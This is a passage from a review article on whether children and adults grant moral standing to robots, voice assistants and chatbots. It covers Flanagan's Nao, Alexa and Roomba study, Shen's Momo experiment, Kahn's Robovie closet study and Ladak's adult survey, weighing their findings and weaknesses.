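Of the children who answered the question, 11% had come across Nao, compared with 82% for Alexa and 69% for Roomba. Nao's higher experience score might therefore be due to its novelty rather than its human shape. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children who had never seen Nao used what they knew about people to make sense of it. A child who had lived with a Nao for a year might have noticed that it never eats and doesn't react to being dropped.

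To account for experience, the researchers asked parents which of four kinds of technology their child had encountered: home devices, toy robots, household robots and educational robots. The number of kinds made no significant difference to any of the results. But this was a crude measure, because a child who had once seen a smart speaker at a friend's house counted the same as one who talked to Alexa every morning.

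Familiarity could also have affected the answers about treatment. Parents may have told their children not to shout at the family's Alexa or kick the Roomba, but few children are likely to have heard such rules about Nao. If these rules raised the scores of the two household devices, they could have hidden a greater concern for the humanoid robot. A study could avoid this problem by using three machines that were equally new to the children.

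### Changes between the ages of 4 and 11

Older children gave lower scores on all three clusters. With each year of age, scores fell by 0.16 points for mind, 0.14 for moral treatment and 0.18 to 0.25 for experience, depending on the machine.

As children got older, the experience they attributed to Nao fell fastest, so the differences between the machines shrank. This may partly be because Nao's scores started higher. Younger children already attributed little experience to Roomba, so its score could not fall much before reaching zero.

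Moral treatment scores fell more slowly with age, and from a much higher level. The yearly change implies an average of about 2.4 at age 4 and 1.4 at age 11. By age 11, the estimated experience scores were practically zero for all three machines. The typical 11-year-old seems to have thought that a machine feels almost nothing, but that hitting or yelling at it is still somewhat wrong. Reinecke and colleagues found much the same with their pictured robot. Older children stopped believing it felt hunger and fear long before they approved of pushing it.

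Part of the decline may be due to young children's tendency to say yes to yes-or-no questions whatever the content. Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the younger children's scores for experience and mind. It is less likely to explain the answers about moral treatment, because those questions offered a choice between "okay" and "not okay".

In the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences release, Flanagan offers a different explanation for the change in moral treatment. She says that children of 4 and 5 seem to think people are not free to attack someone, while older children think attacking is bad but possible. Research that Flanagan and Kushnir review similarly finds that four-year-olds generally believe people have to follow moral rules, while older children come to see following a rule as a decision. On this account, the change reflects how children's understanding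 of rules develops rather than a change in what they believe about machines.

To test this, the researchers would also have needed to ask about hitting a person or a dog. If older children were more lenient about those too, the explanation would look plausible. Reinecke and colleagues included a boy in their stories, and the gap between children's judgments about the boy and the robot widened with age. Changing ideas about rules are therefore probably not the whole explanation, at least for a humanoid robot.

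### Could the machine have acted differently?

Flanagan and colleagues also examined moral agency. In one scenario, someone had programmed Roomba to clean only the bedroom. Children said whether Roomba could choose to do otherwise or had to do what it did. The scenarios for Alexa and Nao involved answering science questions and playing a science game. Between 54% and 58% of the children thought the machine could choose to go against its programming, with no significant difference between the three machines.

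In other scenarios, the machine harmed someone. Roomba and Nao each moved over a person's toe, and Alexa and Nao each said something that made a person cry. Few children thought the machine had hurt the toe on purpose (3% for Roomba and 7% for Nao), but more thought it had made the person cry on purpose (24% for Alexa and 19% for Nao).

Most of the children nevertheless believed that the machine could have avoided the harm. When the harm was a hurt toe, 82% said this of Nao and 74% of Roomba. When it was someone crying, 84% said it of Nao and 79% of Alexa. These differences were small but statistically significant. Only children under 10 reliably leaned towards this belief. In an earlier experiment that Flanagan and Kushnir describe, adults did not expect a robot to stop playing its programmed game when this upset someone, while children aged 5 to 7 were evenly split.

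The type of machine mattered a little for moral agency but made no detectable difference to moral treatment. Children who gave a machine a higher score for mind were more likely to say it could have chosen not to cause harm. The correlations were weak, between 0.20 and 0.29, but appeared for all three machines. This fits Gray and colleagues' suggestion that people connect the capacity to think and plan with responsibility. However, the children did not say whether the machine deserved blame or punishment.

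### Voice assistants at home

Other studies also find that children grant some moral standing to voice assistants. Flanagan and colleagues cite *Children's mental, social, and moral attributions toward a familiar digital voice assistant* (Girouard-Hallam, Streble and Danovitch, 2021) as evidence that younger children are more willing than older ones to believe that voice assistants have moral standing. Older children in that study were also less inclined to attribute social and emotional qualities to the assistant, according to *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (Andries and Robertson, 2023). These similar trends with age suggest that the decline Flanagan and colleagues found for Alexa was not limited to children from one museum.

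In 2022, Andries and Robertson surveyed 166 children aged 8 to 11 and interviewed 28 children, some as young as 6, at two primary schools in central Scotland. Most of the interviews were in groups of three. Of the children surveyed, 92% had a smart speaker at home. The questions used the name Alexa because it was the most common device, and most offered a choice between yes, no and an unsure option such as "maybe".

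| Question | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have feelings? | 28% | 37% | 35% |
| Can it feel offended? | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| Can it think for itself? | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Does it choose to do things? | 13% | 32% | 55% |

The high proportion of unsure answers is a reason to read the average scores in the American study with caution. Flanagan and her co-authors did not offer children a "maybe", so a child who didn't know whether Alexa has feelings had to commit to an answer. An average of around 1 could reflect doubt as much as a belief that Alexa thinks or feels a little.

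Children had much firmer views on how to treat Alexa. When asked whether it was acceptable to be rude to it, 70% said no, 21% said sometimes and 9% said yes. Only 28% thought it had feelings, so at least 42% disapproved of rudeness without being convinced that Alexa could feel anything. This matches the American result that concern about treatment is much more common than belief in feelings.

Many of these children may have been cautious. Only about a third were sure that Alexa had no feelings, and some of the interviewed children said it was better to behave as if it did. One girl had concluded from a video that people underestimate animals' emotions, so she wanted to give smart speakers the benefit of the doubt. For a child like her, moral concern does depend on perceived mind, but the possibility of a mind is enough. If children were also not quite certain that Roomba feels nothing, that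 could help explain why they protected it almost as much as Alexa.

Some of the interviewed children said it was acceptable to be rude to Alexa because it has no feelings. Others objected to rudeness because it is a bad habit, rather than for Alexa's sake. Andries and Robertson take the widespread disapproval of rudeness as a sign that children see voice assistants as having moral qualities, but objecting to rudeness as a bad habit is not evidence that children give Alexa moral standing.

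More than half of the children (55%) also said it was not acceptable to throw away a broken smart speaker. In the interviews, children commonly explained that throwing things away is bad for the environment, so many of these answers may not reflect concern for the device. A few children described an attachment to their own device, and one suggested giving it a gravestone in the garden. None of the interviewed children suggested that switching a smart speaker off would harm it.

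Andries and Robertson contrast the American results with a German study by Festerling and Siraj (2020) of 27 children aged 6 to 10. Some children spoke politely to voice assistants, but more used unfriendly or aggressive language, such as "you stupid thing". Festerling and Siraj inferred that children may see voice assistants as morally inferior to humans.

The two findings are compatible, because Flanagan and her co-authors did not ask about a human, and children can rank Alexa below people while still thinking nobody should yell at it. Rude behaviour is also weak evidence of what a child believes is right. Some of the Scottish children admitted to shouting "Shut up!" at a device that would not stop a timer, even though they thought people should not be rude to it.

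The Scottish study has a narrow sample too, because both schools were in relatively affluent areas. It also relied on what children said about their own behaviour, and in the questionnaire none of them admitted to being impolite to Alexa. It included no robot, so it cannot show whether these children would have judged one differently from Alexa.

### Chatbots based on language models

Alexa is the closest of the three machines to a chatbot, but the version that the American children judged could do much less than ChatGPT. The researchers were already interviewing children in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. One 6-year-old explained why Alexa cannot get upset: "I tried it before but she's like 'I'm not sure about that'". A chatbot based on a large language model would probably have given a fluent reply about being upset, or about why it cannot be.

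Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children may lose their belief in a machine's mind as they get older because they run into more of its mistakes and limits. If so, children who grow up with more capable chatbots may keep the belief for longer. This explanation is uncertain, though, because the researchers' measure of exposure to technology did not predict children's answers.

Research on chatbots confirms that children can respond socially to a machine without a human-like body, but it has mostly addressed other questions. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* reviews 35 studies published between 2022 and 2025, in which children used chatbots for purposes such as storytelling, learning and talking about mental health. It concludes that coherent conversation is enough to make children attribute human characteristics to a chatbot, whatever it looks like. This agrees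 with the finding that Alexa and Nao scored about equally on mind.

However, the evidence doesn't establish that language alone is enough to make children see a chatbot as a person. The review also lists human-like personas and non-human characters as features that encourage this, so some of the children encountered more than plain conversation. A researcher would have to remove these features and see whether children still view the chatbot as a person.

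The review also provides limited evidence about moral standing. It draws on quotations from children, observations of their behaviour and reports from parents or experts. These can show that a child was courteous to a chatbot one moment and abusive the next, but not whether the child thought the abuse was wrong. They also cannot be compared with a score of 1.95 for Alexa, because the children in the studies were not all asked the same questions.

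*The Minds That Matter*, a recent paper by Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi, examines more directly how a robot's mental capacities affect children's evaluations of it and their trust in it. These judgments differ from judgments of moral standing, since a child can distrust a robot and still think it wrong to hurt it.

If children judged chatbots as they judged Alexa, they would attribute some thought and emotion to them but hardly any physical sensation, and would think they deserve about as much protection from yelling as a humanoid robot. They might well still attribute little sensation to chatbots as they grow up, since the adults surveyed by Ladak and colleagues thought ChatGPT no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock. The prediction about yelling is less certain, because children who object to yelling at Alexa may be thinking of the device, which sits in the kitchen and belongs to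 the family, and a chatbot on a school laptop has no device of its own.

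## Encounters with a physical robot and with an on-screen character

In the studies by Reinecke and colleagues and by Flanagan and colleagues, children saw the machines only on an iPad. Other researchers have let people meet a machine, talk to it and then watch something bad happen to it. Some of them also ran the same encounter with an on-screen character, which is the most direct way to test whether a body matters. Having a body made a large difference in the first such experiment where researchers asked children about moral standing.

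### A robot and a phone, both called Momo

Shen interviewed 120 children for *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (2015), a University of Washington dissertation. Half were aged 8 or 9 and half were 14 or 15. In each age group, 30 met a humanoid robot called Momo and 30 met Momo on a phone.

The robot was a RoboMe, a toy about 30 cm tall that moves on wheels and has an iPhone for a head. An app on the iPhone showed Momo's face and controlled its speech. For the on-screen version, Shen took the iPhone out of the robot and put it on a stand. Momo kept the same face, voice and name.

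Each child spent about eight minutes with Momo, which introduced itself, talked about its hobbies, told a joke and returned a compliment. Only the physical robot could shake the child's hand and dance. The children could then ask Momo their own questions. It could answer very few, and Shen made sure that every child heard it fail to answer at least twice.

Next, an assistant who was secretly part of the experiment came in to fetch a book and asked Momo, "How are you?" Momo responded with its age. After five failed attempts, the assistant said, "This is frustrating!", hit Momo on the head with the book and left. Momo looked dazed, its face went blank, and it said it had lost some data.

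The interview began with three questions:

- Was it all right or not all right to hit Momo?
- Why?
- Would it be all right in Comoros, if people there usually hit robots like Momo when they get frustrated?

Shen counted a child as recognising a moral obligation to Momo only if the child said the hit was not all right, said the same about Comoros, and gave at least one reason that concerned Momo itself, such as "Momo will be sad" rather than "Its owner will be sad". This is a much better test of moral standing than asking whether mistreatment is "okay", because it excludes children who object only for the owner's sake.

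The children answered the same questions about hitting a person, a pet and a mobile phone that can only make calls and send texts. They rated how serious each hit was, from 1 (all right) to 9 (not all right). They also said whether it was all right to own and sell each of the four, or to test a new kind of medical ray on them, and whether each had a right not to be treated in these ways.

### Similar disapproval for different reasons

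| Judgment | Robot, ages 8–9 | Phone, ages 8–9 | Robot, ages 14–15 | Phone, ages 14–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not all right to hit Momo | 100% | 100% | 90% | 57% |
| Moral obligation to Momo | 93% | 47% | 43% | 17% |
| Seriousness of hitting Momo (1–9) | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Momo has a right not to be experimented on | 69% | 27% | 3% | 3% |
| Not all right to hit a basic phone | 70% | 67% | 47% | 30% |

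Every child aged 8 or 9 said it was not all right to hit Momo, whichever version they had met. But almost all of those who met the robot recognised an obligation to Momo itself, compared with fewer than half of those who met Momo on a phone screen. The teenagers were less concerned than the children about both versions, but they too showed much more concern for the robot.

The result for the teenagers is less certain. Shen accepted some reasons that earlier research had not, such as simply stating that Momo has emotions. When she excluded these reasons, the difference among the younger children remained significant (77% against 47%), but the difference among the teenagers (30% against 13%) could have been due to chance.

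The children's answers about the basic phone show that a child's saying it is wrong to hit something is weak evidence of concern for the thing itself. About two-thirds of the younger children objected to hitting the phone, but only two children in the whole study objected for the phone's own sake. Similarly, 36 of the 60 children who recognised no obligation to Momo still rated the hit at 5 or higher for seriousness. All 36 had mentioned harm to people, usually to their property.

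This casts doubt on the finding that children think Nao and Alexa deserve about equal protection. If Shen had asked the younger children only how wrong it was to hit Momo, as Flanagan and colleagues did for their machines, she would have found no clear difference between the robot and the phone either. Nao and Alexa could therefore differ in moral standing despite their near-identical scores, because more children may have objected for the machine's own sake in Nao's case and for the owner's sake in Alexa's.

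Hardly any children in either version thought that Momo had a right not to be owned and sold. This is weak evidence about whether they gave Momo moral standing, because most of them also thought that pets had no such right, yet nearly all thought that hitting a pet would wrong it.

The experiment also had weaknesses. Most of the children were white and came from well-off families around Seattle. The lead researcher ran every session and knew which version of Momo each child had met, which could have influenced the interviews. A second person recoded 32 of the interviews and largely agreed with the original coding, but this could not correct any bias in the interviews themselves.

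### Why the body mattered

This difference does not seem to arise just because a robot's body can break. Some children mentioned physical harm to the robot, and none mentioned it for the on-screen Momo. But when Shen excluded physical harm as a reason, the same number of children still qualified as recognising an obligation to the robot, because they had all given another reason too.

Most of the other reasons concerned feelings. Among the younger children who recognised an obligation to the robot, 71% said the hit had hurt it emotionally. The teenagers who recognised an obligation talked more about fairness, since Momo had only misheard a question, and about what Shen calls artificial emotion. Children who cited artificial emotion knew that Momo's feelings came from its programming but thought they mattered anyway. One 14-year-old said that if code makes robots feel sad, "then they are still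 sad".

Shen suggests that the body made Momo seem more capable of suffering psychological harm. This would fit the view that a body matters as evidence of a mind. However, she did not ask all the children how much Momo could feel, so she could not check whether the body still mattered among children who thought Momo could feel the same amount. Children may also have decided first that the hit was wrong and then looked for a reason.

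Alternatively, the children may not have thought that the book really hit the on-screen Momo. It struck an iPhone, and a child may see Momo as a character inside the phone that a blow can't reach. In that case, the children may have granted both versions the same moral standing but thought that only the robot was harmed. The answers about experiments count slightly against this, since the younger children also gave the robot more protection from a medical ray. But a ray is also physical, and a child might not see how it could affect a character on a screen.

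### Robovie in the closet

Shen's interview built on an earlier study at the same university. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues introduced 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 to Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. The sessions took place in 2007, according to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, and the idea for the experiment came from a film scene in which someone shuts a robot in a closet.

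Robovie was much more sociable than Momo. For 15 minutes it chatted with each child, explained a coral aquarium, asked for a hug and played a guessing game. Hidden operators controlled what it did and said, but 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that a person was controlling it.

An experimenter then interrupted the game during Robovie's turn to guess and told it to go into the closet. Robovie said that this was unfair, that the experimenter had hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway.

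Just over half of the children (54%) said that this was not all right. Almost all (98%) would have objected if the experimenter had done the same to a person, and none if it had been a broom. The three conditions for a moral obligation to Robovie were met by 31% of the children, compared with 74% for a person.

| Judgment | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
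| Not all right to put it in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| Not all right to interrupt its turn | 70% | 93% | 57% |
| Not all right for aliens to crush it | 87% | 93% | 57% |
| Average moral score (0–14) | 8.3 | 8.9 | 5.6 |

On average, the 15-year-olds granted Robovie less moral standing than the younger children did, but they were divided. Almost half of them (14 of 30) belonged to a group of children who gave low scores for Robovie's mind and moral standing, compared with 11 of the 60 younger children. Many of the other 15-year-olds took Robovie as seriously as the younger children did. The moral scores also didn't decline steadily with age, since the 12-year-olds scored at least as high as the 9-year-olds on all of these questions.

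The question about aliens was meant to remove human owners from the scenario. The children imagined that aliens had come to an Earth with no people, only robots like Robovie. Most still objected to crushing a robot for recycling (79%) or selling it to other aliens (63%). Yet only 11% had said that a person cannot sell Robovie, though the children may have taken that question to be about what the law allows.

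Kahn and colleagues also provide some evidence that moral concern does not always match perceived mind. Eight children scored high on the moral questions although they credited Robovie with few mental states. Another 28 thought Robovie had a rich mental life but gave only middling answers to the moral questions.

Differences between studies, such as that between Robovie's 31% and the on-screen Momo's 47%, may reflect what was done to the machine as much as the type of machine, so this comparison does not show that a body is no advantage. Robovie was put in a closet, while Momo was hit, and children think being put in a closet is less serious than being hit even when it happens to a person. At least 87% of the children in each of Shen's groups recognised an obligation not to hit a person, compared with 74% for putting a person in a closet.

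More children objected to interrupting Robovie's game (73%) than to putting it in the closet. Someone can also interrupt a chatbot's turn in a game, so at least one of the wrongs the children saw did not require a body. But the study did not include an on-screen Robovie, so it cannot show whether the children would have felt the same about a program.

Children sometimes mistreat robots they meet in person. Shen describes a field study by Nomura and colleagues (2015), who interviewed 23 children aged 5 to 9 after seeing them punch, kick or otherwise abuse a Robovie robot in a Japanese shopping mall. About half believed the abuse was stressful or painful for the robot. The study does not show whether the children thought they had done something wrong.

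### Adults' empathy for real and simulated robots

Most comparable experiments with adults measured something other than moral standing, such as empathy. Seo, Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2015), in *Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?*, had people play Sudoku with either a physical Nao or a simulated one on a computer screen. As Shen describes it, Nao began to malfunction during the game. It said it had a virus, that the only cure would erase its memory, and that it did not want this. After a researcher "fixed" it, Nao restarted with a different voice and introduced itself as if it had never met the participant.

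Participants rated how strongly they had felt emotions such as alarm, concern and worry. Their average rating was higher for the physical Nao, but *Poor Thing!* says in its abstract only that people "may empathize more" with a physical robot. Kwak and colleagues (2013), in *What Makes People Empathize with an Emotional Robot?*, also found more empathy for a physical robot than for one without a body.

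In Robohub's *Would you feel sorry for a simulated robot?*, the researchers say that the hardest part was designing a believable scenario that made people feel sorry for the robot, and that they ended up working with an art company. Seo describes in a master's thesis how they tested the scenario by comparing it with a version in which the robot did nothing to arouse empathy.

Empathy is a feeling, while granting moral standing means judging that someone can wrong the robot. Filmgoers may cry over a character without thinking that the scriptwriter has wronged anyone. People can also condemn cruelty to an animal they feel no empathy for. In the Sudoku experiment, it is unclear who could have wronged Nao, since the researcher was trying to repair it. Participants who felt alarmed or worried may simply have thought they had broken an expensive robot.

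There is less evidence on adults' moral judgments of a robot they have met. Shen cites a study by Severson (2010) in which children and 26 adults judged whether it was wrong to hit Pleo, a robot dinosaur. By a strict test like Shen's, 42% of 7-year-olds and 52% of 10-year-olds recognised a moral obligation to Pleo, but only 12% of adults did. So most adults may not grant a robot moral standing even when it is in the room with them. But Pleo looks like an animal and doesn't hold conversations, so adults might judge a talking humanoid robot differently.

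### Having a body and being in the room

Unlike an animated character, a robot in the room has a physical body and shares the person's space. To separate the effects of body and presence, a researcher needs a third version, in which people see the real robot over a live video link, so that it has a body but is not in the room. If people respond to this robot as they do to the animation, presence matters more than the body, whereas the body matters more if they respond as they do to the robot in the room.

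*The Benefit of Being Physically Present* (Li, 2015) reviewed 33 experiments that compared robots in the room, robots on video and virtual characters. People generally responded more positively to a robot in the room than to the same robot on a screen, and found it more persuasive. When a robot and a virtual character both appeared on a screen, people responded to them similarly. Li concluded that people respond to the robot's physical presence rather than to its having a physical body.

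This conclusion may not hold for moral standing, because the experiments mostly measured outcomes such as persuasion, attitudes and task performance. A human-like body also increases adults' moral concern in written profiles, where no machine is present.

If Li's conclusion did extend to moral standing, however, it could also explain why Nao and Alexa received similar treatment scores. Flanagan and colleagues showed both machines on video, so Nao could not benefit from being physically present. Children might protect Nao more if they met it in person, and the same could be true of Reinecke and colleagues' pictured robot.

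Shen's experiment doesn't separate the effect of having a body from the effect of being present. The on-screen Momo may also have been present, since its phone stood on the table in front of the child, where the assistant could hit it. The robot had a body that could move, and the children had shaken its hand. The body, the movement or the touch could have increased their concern. A third group could have watched the robot over a live video link while the assistant hit it in another room, and a fourth could have met a robot that never moved or shook hands.

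### An on-screen character is not a chatbot

The on-screen Momo is the closest thing to a chatbot in these experiments, but it had a face that could look happy, sad or confused, and it looked dazed when the assistant hit it. ChatGPT shows no such reaction. If the face partly explains why 47% of the younger children recognised an obligation to the on-screen Momo, fewer might recognise one to a program without a face.

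Momo, however, was very bad at conversation. It misunderstood simple questions, and when the assistant hit it, it reported a technical fault instead of saying it was hurt. A modern chatbot can discuss its treatment at length, and another experiment that Shen describes suggests that this ability could matter a great deal. In *Children Attribute Moral Standing to a Personified Agent*, Freier (2008) had children aged 8 and 9 play noughts and crosses with a human-looking character on a screen. The children then watched a researcher call the character stupid for making a poor move.

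For some children, the character replied that the insult had hurt its feelings and that it deserved respect. For others, it did not object. Ninety percent of the children who heard the protest judged the insult a moral violation, compared with 47% of those who did not. Freier did not require children to give a reason that concerned the character itself, so these figures may include some who only thought insults are rude. Still, the protest made a difference of 43 percentage points, about as large as the one the body made among Shen's younger children.

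A chatbot could therefore receive more or less concern than the on-screen Momo, depending on whether its lack of a face or its better conversation has the larger effect. An experiment could test this by giving the same language model a robot body, an animated face or only a text window, and having someone insult it in each version. The insult and the model's reply could be the same in all three.

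## Adults' ratings of robots, chatbots and voice assistants side by side

Ladak and colleagues asked 975 US adults about a humanoid robot, voice assistants and modern chatbots in one online survey, a combination that none of the studies described so far included. Of the three types, respondents gave the most moral standing to the robot, Sophia, followed by the chatbots and then Alexa and Siri. The differences were modest, and respondents gave every AI in the survey less moral standing than an ant.

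### Twenty-six entities on one scale

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and matched them to the US population on age, sex and ethnicity. They excluded 133 of the 1,108 people who finished the survey for failing an attention check. Each participant rated 13 entities drawn at random from a list of 26.

The list included 14 AIs. The chatbots were ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika and the mental health chatbot Wysa. The voice assistants were Alexa and Siri. The robots were Sophia, Roomba, the four-legged industrial robot Spot, and Jennie, a robotic puppy that keeps people company. The others were Tesla's Full Self-Driving car, the image generator DALL-E, a program called AgentGPT that carries out tasks on its own, and the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Cicero. The 12 other entities were an adult human, a toddler,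 a chimpanzee, a cat, a chicken, a crab, an ant, a corporation, a river, a hard drive, a rock and a plate.

Participants saw a picture of each entity and read two sentences about it. They then answered two questions on each of four topics, using a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("a great deal"):

- For **experience**, how far can it feel physical or emotional pain, and how far can it feel pleasure?
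- For **agency**, how far can it make plans and work towards goals, and how far can it control itself?
- For **moral standing**, how wrong would it be for someone to harm it, and how far does it deserve moral concern?
- For **moral agency**, how wrong would it be for it to harm a person, and how far would it deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome?

The researchers averaged the two answers on each topic. They compared averages using effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. They called an effect size of at least 0.8 large, one from 0.5 to 0.8 medium, and anything smaller that was still statistically significant small. Each entity received nearly 500 ratings, so the survey could detect slight differences.

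### Sophia above the chatbots, and the chatbots above Alexa and Siri

Average ratings of the AIs' moral standing ranged from 18.41 for Roomba to 35.92 for Jennie. Average ratings of their experience were lower and varied less, from 4.86 for Roomba to 16.87 for Jennie. The table shows how participants rated some pairs of AIs.

| Pair | Perceived experience | Moral standing |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia and Replika | No clear difference | Sophia higher (small) |
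| Sophia and ChatGPT | Sophia higher (small) | Sophia higher (small) |
| Sophia and Alexa or Siri | Sophia higher (small) | Sophia higher (medium) |
| ChatGPT and Alexa or Siri | No clear difference | ChatGPT higher (small) |
| Replika and Alexa or Siri | Replika higher (small) | Replika higher (small) |
| Spot and ChatGPT | No clear difference | Spot higher (small) |
| Jennie and Roomba | Jennie higher (medium) | Jennie higher (medium) |

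The three chatbots did not differ clearly in moral standing, despite being presented differently. ChatGPT's description mentioned only conversation and information, while Wysa had a penguin-like virtual body. Replika's description promised emotional support and mentioned a human-like virtual body. These features gave Replika slightly more perceived experience than ChatGPT, but no detectable advantage in moral standing.

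The children in Flanagan and colleagues' study, by contrast, objected about equally to mistreating Nao and Alexa, so adults may draw a distinction that children do not. But the studies used different questions. The children may have been stating a general rule against hitting and yelling, while the adults rated how much moral concern each entity deserved. Sophia also looks much more like a person than Nao does, with a face modelled on a woman's.

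### Every AI below an ant

The differences between AIs look small compared with the differences between AIs and animals. Moral standing ratings for the 26 entities ranged from 11.74 for the rock to 95.39 for the adult human. All 14 AIs fell within 17.5 points of each other, about a fifth of that range. The ant was rated higher than every AI, and the difference was medium-sized for Jennie and Sophia and large for the other twelve. At the low end, participants did not clearly distinguish between Roomba and a hard drive.

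In other surveys that Ladak and colleagues review, people also placed AI near the edge of moral concern. Pauketat and Anthis found that people put "artificial intelligence" and "robots" further from the centre of their moral circle than apple trees and murderers. Rottman and colleagues found similar results for a supercomputer, an intelligent robot and a self-driving car. When Lima and colleagues asked about 11 possible rights for AIs, most people weakly supported protection against cruelty and did not support the other ten.

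This fits the idea that people treat AI as a single category, at least when they compare it with living things. A further analysis by Ladak and colleagues seems to support this idea. They used a statistical model to predict moral standing from perceived agency and experience across all 26 entities. At zero perceived mind, the model predicted moral standing 17.7 points lower for AIs than for other entities.

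But this figure is a poor measure of prejudice against machines. The "something else" group mixes people and animals with a river, a corporation and three lifeless objects, and the AIs scored at least as high as the objects. The penalty must come from comparing AIs with the rest of the group, which receives more moral standing than its members' perceived minds alone would predict. In the model, each additional point of perceived agency or experience also went with a slightly larger rise in moral standing for AIs than for the other entities. The penalty might therefore shrink if people came to see a rich mind in an AI, but no AI in the survey was rated high enough in agency and experience to test this.

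Participants thought the river had hardly any experience but gave it more moral standing than every AI. Many were probably thinking of the people and animals that depend on it, since the description mentioned fresh water and ecosystems. They may instead have believed that a river matters for its own sake, as some environmental philosophers do. If the first explanation is right, answers to the same two questions could also reflect reasons to spare a robot other than concern for the robot itself.

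Moral agency ratings followed a different pattern. The Full Self-Driving car scored highest among the AIs, at 54.58, and did not differ clearly from a chimpanzee, but its moral standing was far below an ant's. People were fairly willing to hold the car responsible for harm but did not think harming it mattered much. Ladak and colleagues suggest that its high agency score may reflect the severe accidents a car can cause.

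### Which bodies made a difference

Sophia and Replika are the most informative pair for separating the effect of having a body from that of perceived mind. Participants rated the two as about equally able to feel but gave Sophia more moral standing, which suggests that perceived ability to feel isn't all that matters. Sophia's physical body is a plausible explanation for the difference, since Replika has only a figure on a screen.

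Participants also credited Sophia with slightly more agency than Replika. In the model for the 14 AIs, agency was also related to moral standing, though less strongly than experience was, so part of Sophia's small advantage could come from the impression that it plans and controls itself better. Sophia's fame could also have contributed, since some participants may have known that it holds Saudi citizenship or seen it give interviews.

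Participants attributed the most moral standing to Jennie, Sophia, Spot and the Full Self-Driving car, all of which have physical bodies. They gave Spot and the car more moral standing than ChatGPT despite judging them no more capable of feeling. Ladak and colleagues suggest that having a body, especially a human-like one, may raise an AI's moral standing regardless of how much of a mind people think it has.

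Roomba is the exception. It also has a body, but it scored lowest of all 14. Participants gave more moral standing to each of the three chatbots, which have no bodies, so a physical body is not enough for a high rating. Unlike Jennie, Sophia and Spot, Roomba does not look like any living thing.

Even that explanation doesn't account for the Full Self-Driving car, which looks no more alive than Roomba. The car may have scored well because it is expensive, or because anyone who damages a moving car endangers the people inside. Ladak and colleagues tested whether concern for property could explain their findings and thought it unlikely. Danger to passengers is a separate explanation, and it would apply to the car more than to any other AI on the list.

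A human shape also does not seem to be necessary for a high rating. Jennie, a robot puppy, scored at least as high as Sophia. Participants also thought Jennie could feel more than Sophia, even though only Sophia can hold a conversation. People are used to thinking of puppies as creatures that feel, and Jennie was described as responding to touch with realistic movements, facial expressions and sounds. Looking like an animal that people already care about may raise adults' ratings of a robot as much as looking like a person does.

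Jennie also scored lowest of all the AIs on agency, at 21.85. Cicero, a program that negotiates with and deceives other players in the board game Diplomacy, scored highest on agency, at 39.42, but lower than the chatbots on moral standing. So being clever or strategic does not appear to raise an AI's moral standing much. This fits Gray and colleagues' view that experience matters more than agency for moral standing.

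### How much of the gap perceived mind explains

The survey also gives a rough estimate of how much perceived experience contributes to differences in moral standing between AIs. In the model for the 14 AIs, Ladak and colleagues estimated coefficients of 0.43 for experience and 0.20 for agency. The model therefore predicts a 4.3-point difference in moral standing between two ratings that differ by 10 points on experience but not on agency.

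Jennie and Roomba show what this implies for the two ends of the ranking:

- Jennie's average experience score was 16.87 and Roomba's was 4.86, a gap of 12.01 points.
- Multiplying this gap by 0.43 gives a predicted difference in moral standing of about 5.2 points.
- The actual difference was 35.92 minus 18.41, or about 17.5 points.

Perceived experience would thus account for about 30% of the gap. Jennie scored lower than Roomba on agency, so agency cannot explain any of the rest, and including it would make the predicted difference slightly smaller than 5.2 points.

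The remaining 12 points arise because participants gave Jennie, the robot puppy, more moral standing than the full equation predicts from the mind they perceived in it, and gave Roomba, the vacuum cleaner, less. The equation starts from a baseline of 17.17, the predicted moral standing of an AI that a participant thinks has no mind at all. Adding the contributions of Jennie's perceived experience and agency brings its prediction to about 28.8, roughly 7 points below its actual score. Roomba's prediction is at least 23.6, more than 5 points above its actual score. These gaps may be due to the robots' looks or their purposes, since people buy Jennie for company and Roomba to clean the floor.

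The 30% estimate is rough. The model included a separate baseline for each AI, so the coefficient of 0.43 mostly describes differences between answers about the same AI. For example, participants who think Jennie can feel a lot tend to give it more moral standing than those who think it feels little. Across AIs, average moral standing may rise with average perceived experience at a different rate. If that rate is higher, perceived experience explains more than 30% of the gap.

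The questions covered pain and pleasure, so they could also have missed other feelings that people attribute to Jennie. Someone who doubts that a robot puppy feels pain may still have a vague sense that it could be frightened or lonely. If the questions missed this, the estimate would again be too low.

Other problems could instead make the link between perceived experience and moral standing look stronger than it is. Participants answered the questions about feeling and moral standing on the same page, so some may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. And since nobody manipulated perceived experience, the coefficient does not show that it causes people to attribute moral standing. A soft face with big eyes could raise both ratings without either affecting the other. Unlike a comparison of finished products, a conjoint experiment can separate the effects of appearance and emotional expression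 because it varies features independently.

Together, agency and experience accounted for 18% of the variation in moral standing ratings across the 14 AIs. Perceived mind therefore matters, but most of the variation remains unexplained. Some of it will reflect differences between people, since one person may give every machine a high rating and another may give them all zero.

### Eight earlier machines

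Before ChatGPT existed, Jacobs, Gazzaz and Kingstone (2022), in *Mind the Robot!*, set out to apply Gray and colleagues' method to a wider set of robots than the one in the original study. According to Ladak and colleagues' summary, participants saw pictures and short descriptions of eight real AIs and of living things ranging from bacteria to chimpanzees. The AIs were Alexa, Siri, Roomba, Sophia, Atlas, Maslo, Sphero and Beam, a robot for video calls.

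Sophia and Atlas, the two human-like robots, received the highest ratings for both agency and experience. Roomba was lowest on experience and Beam was lowest on agency. Participants thought all eight had less experience than a human fetus, and more agency than a fetus but less than a frog.

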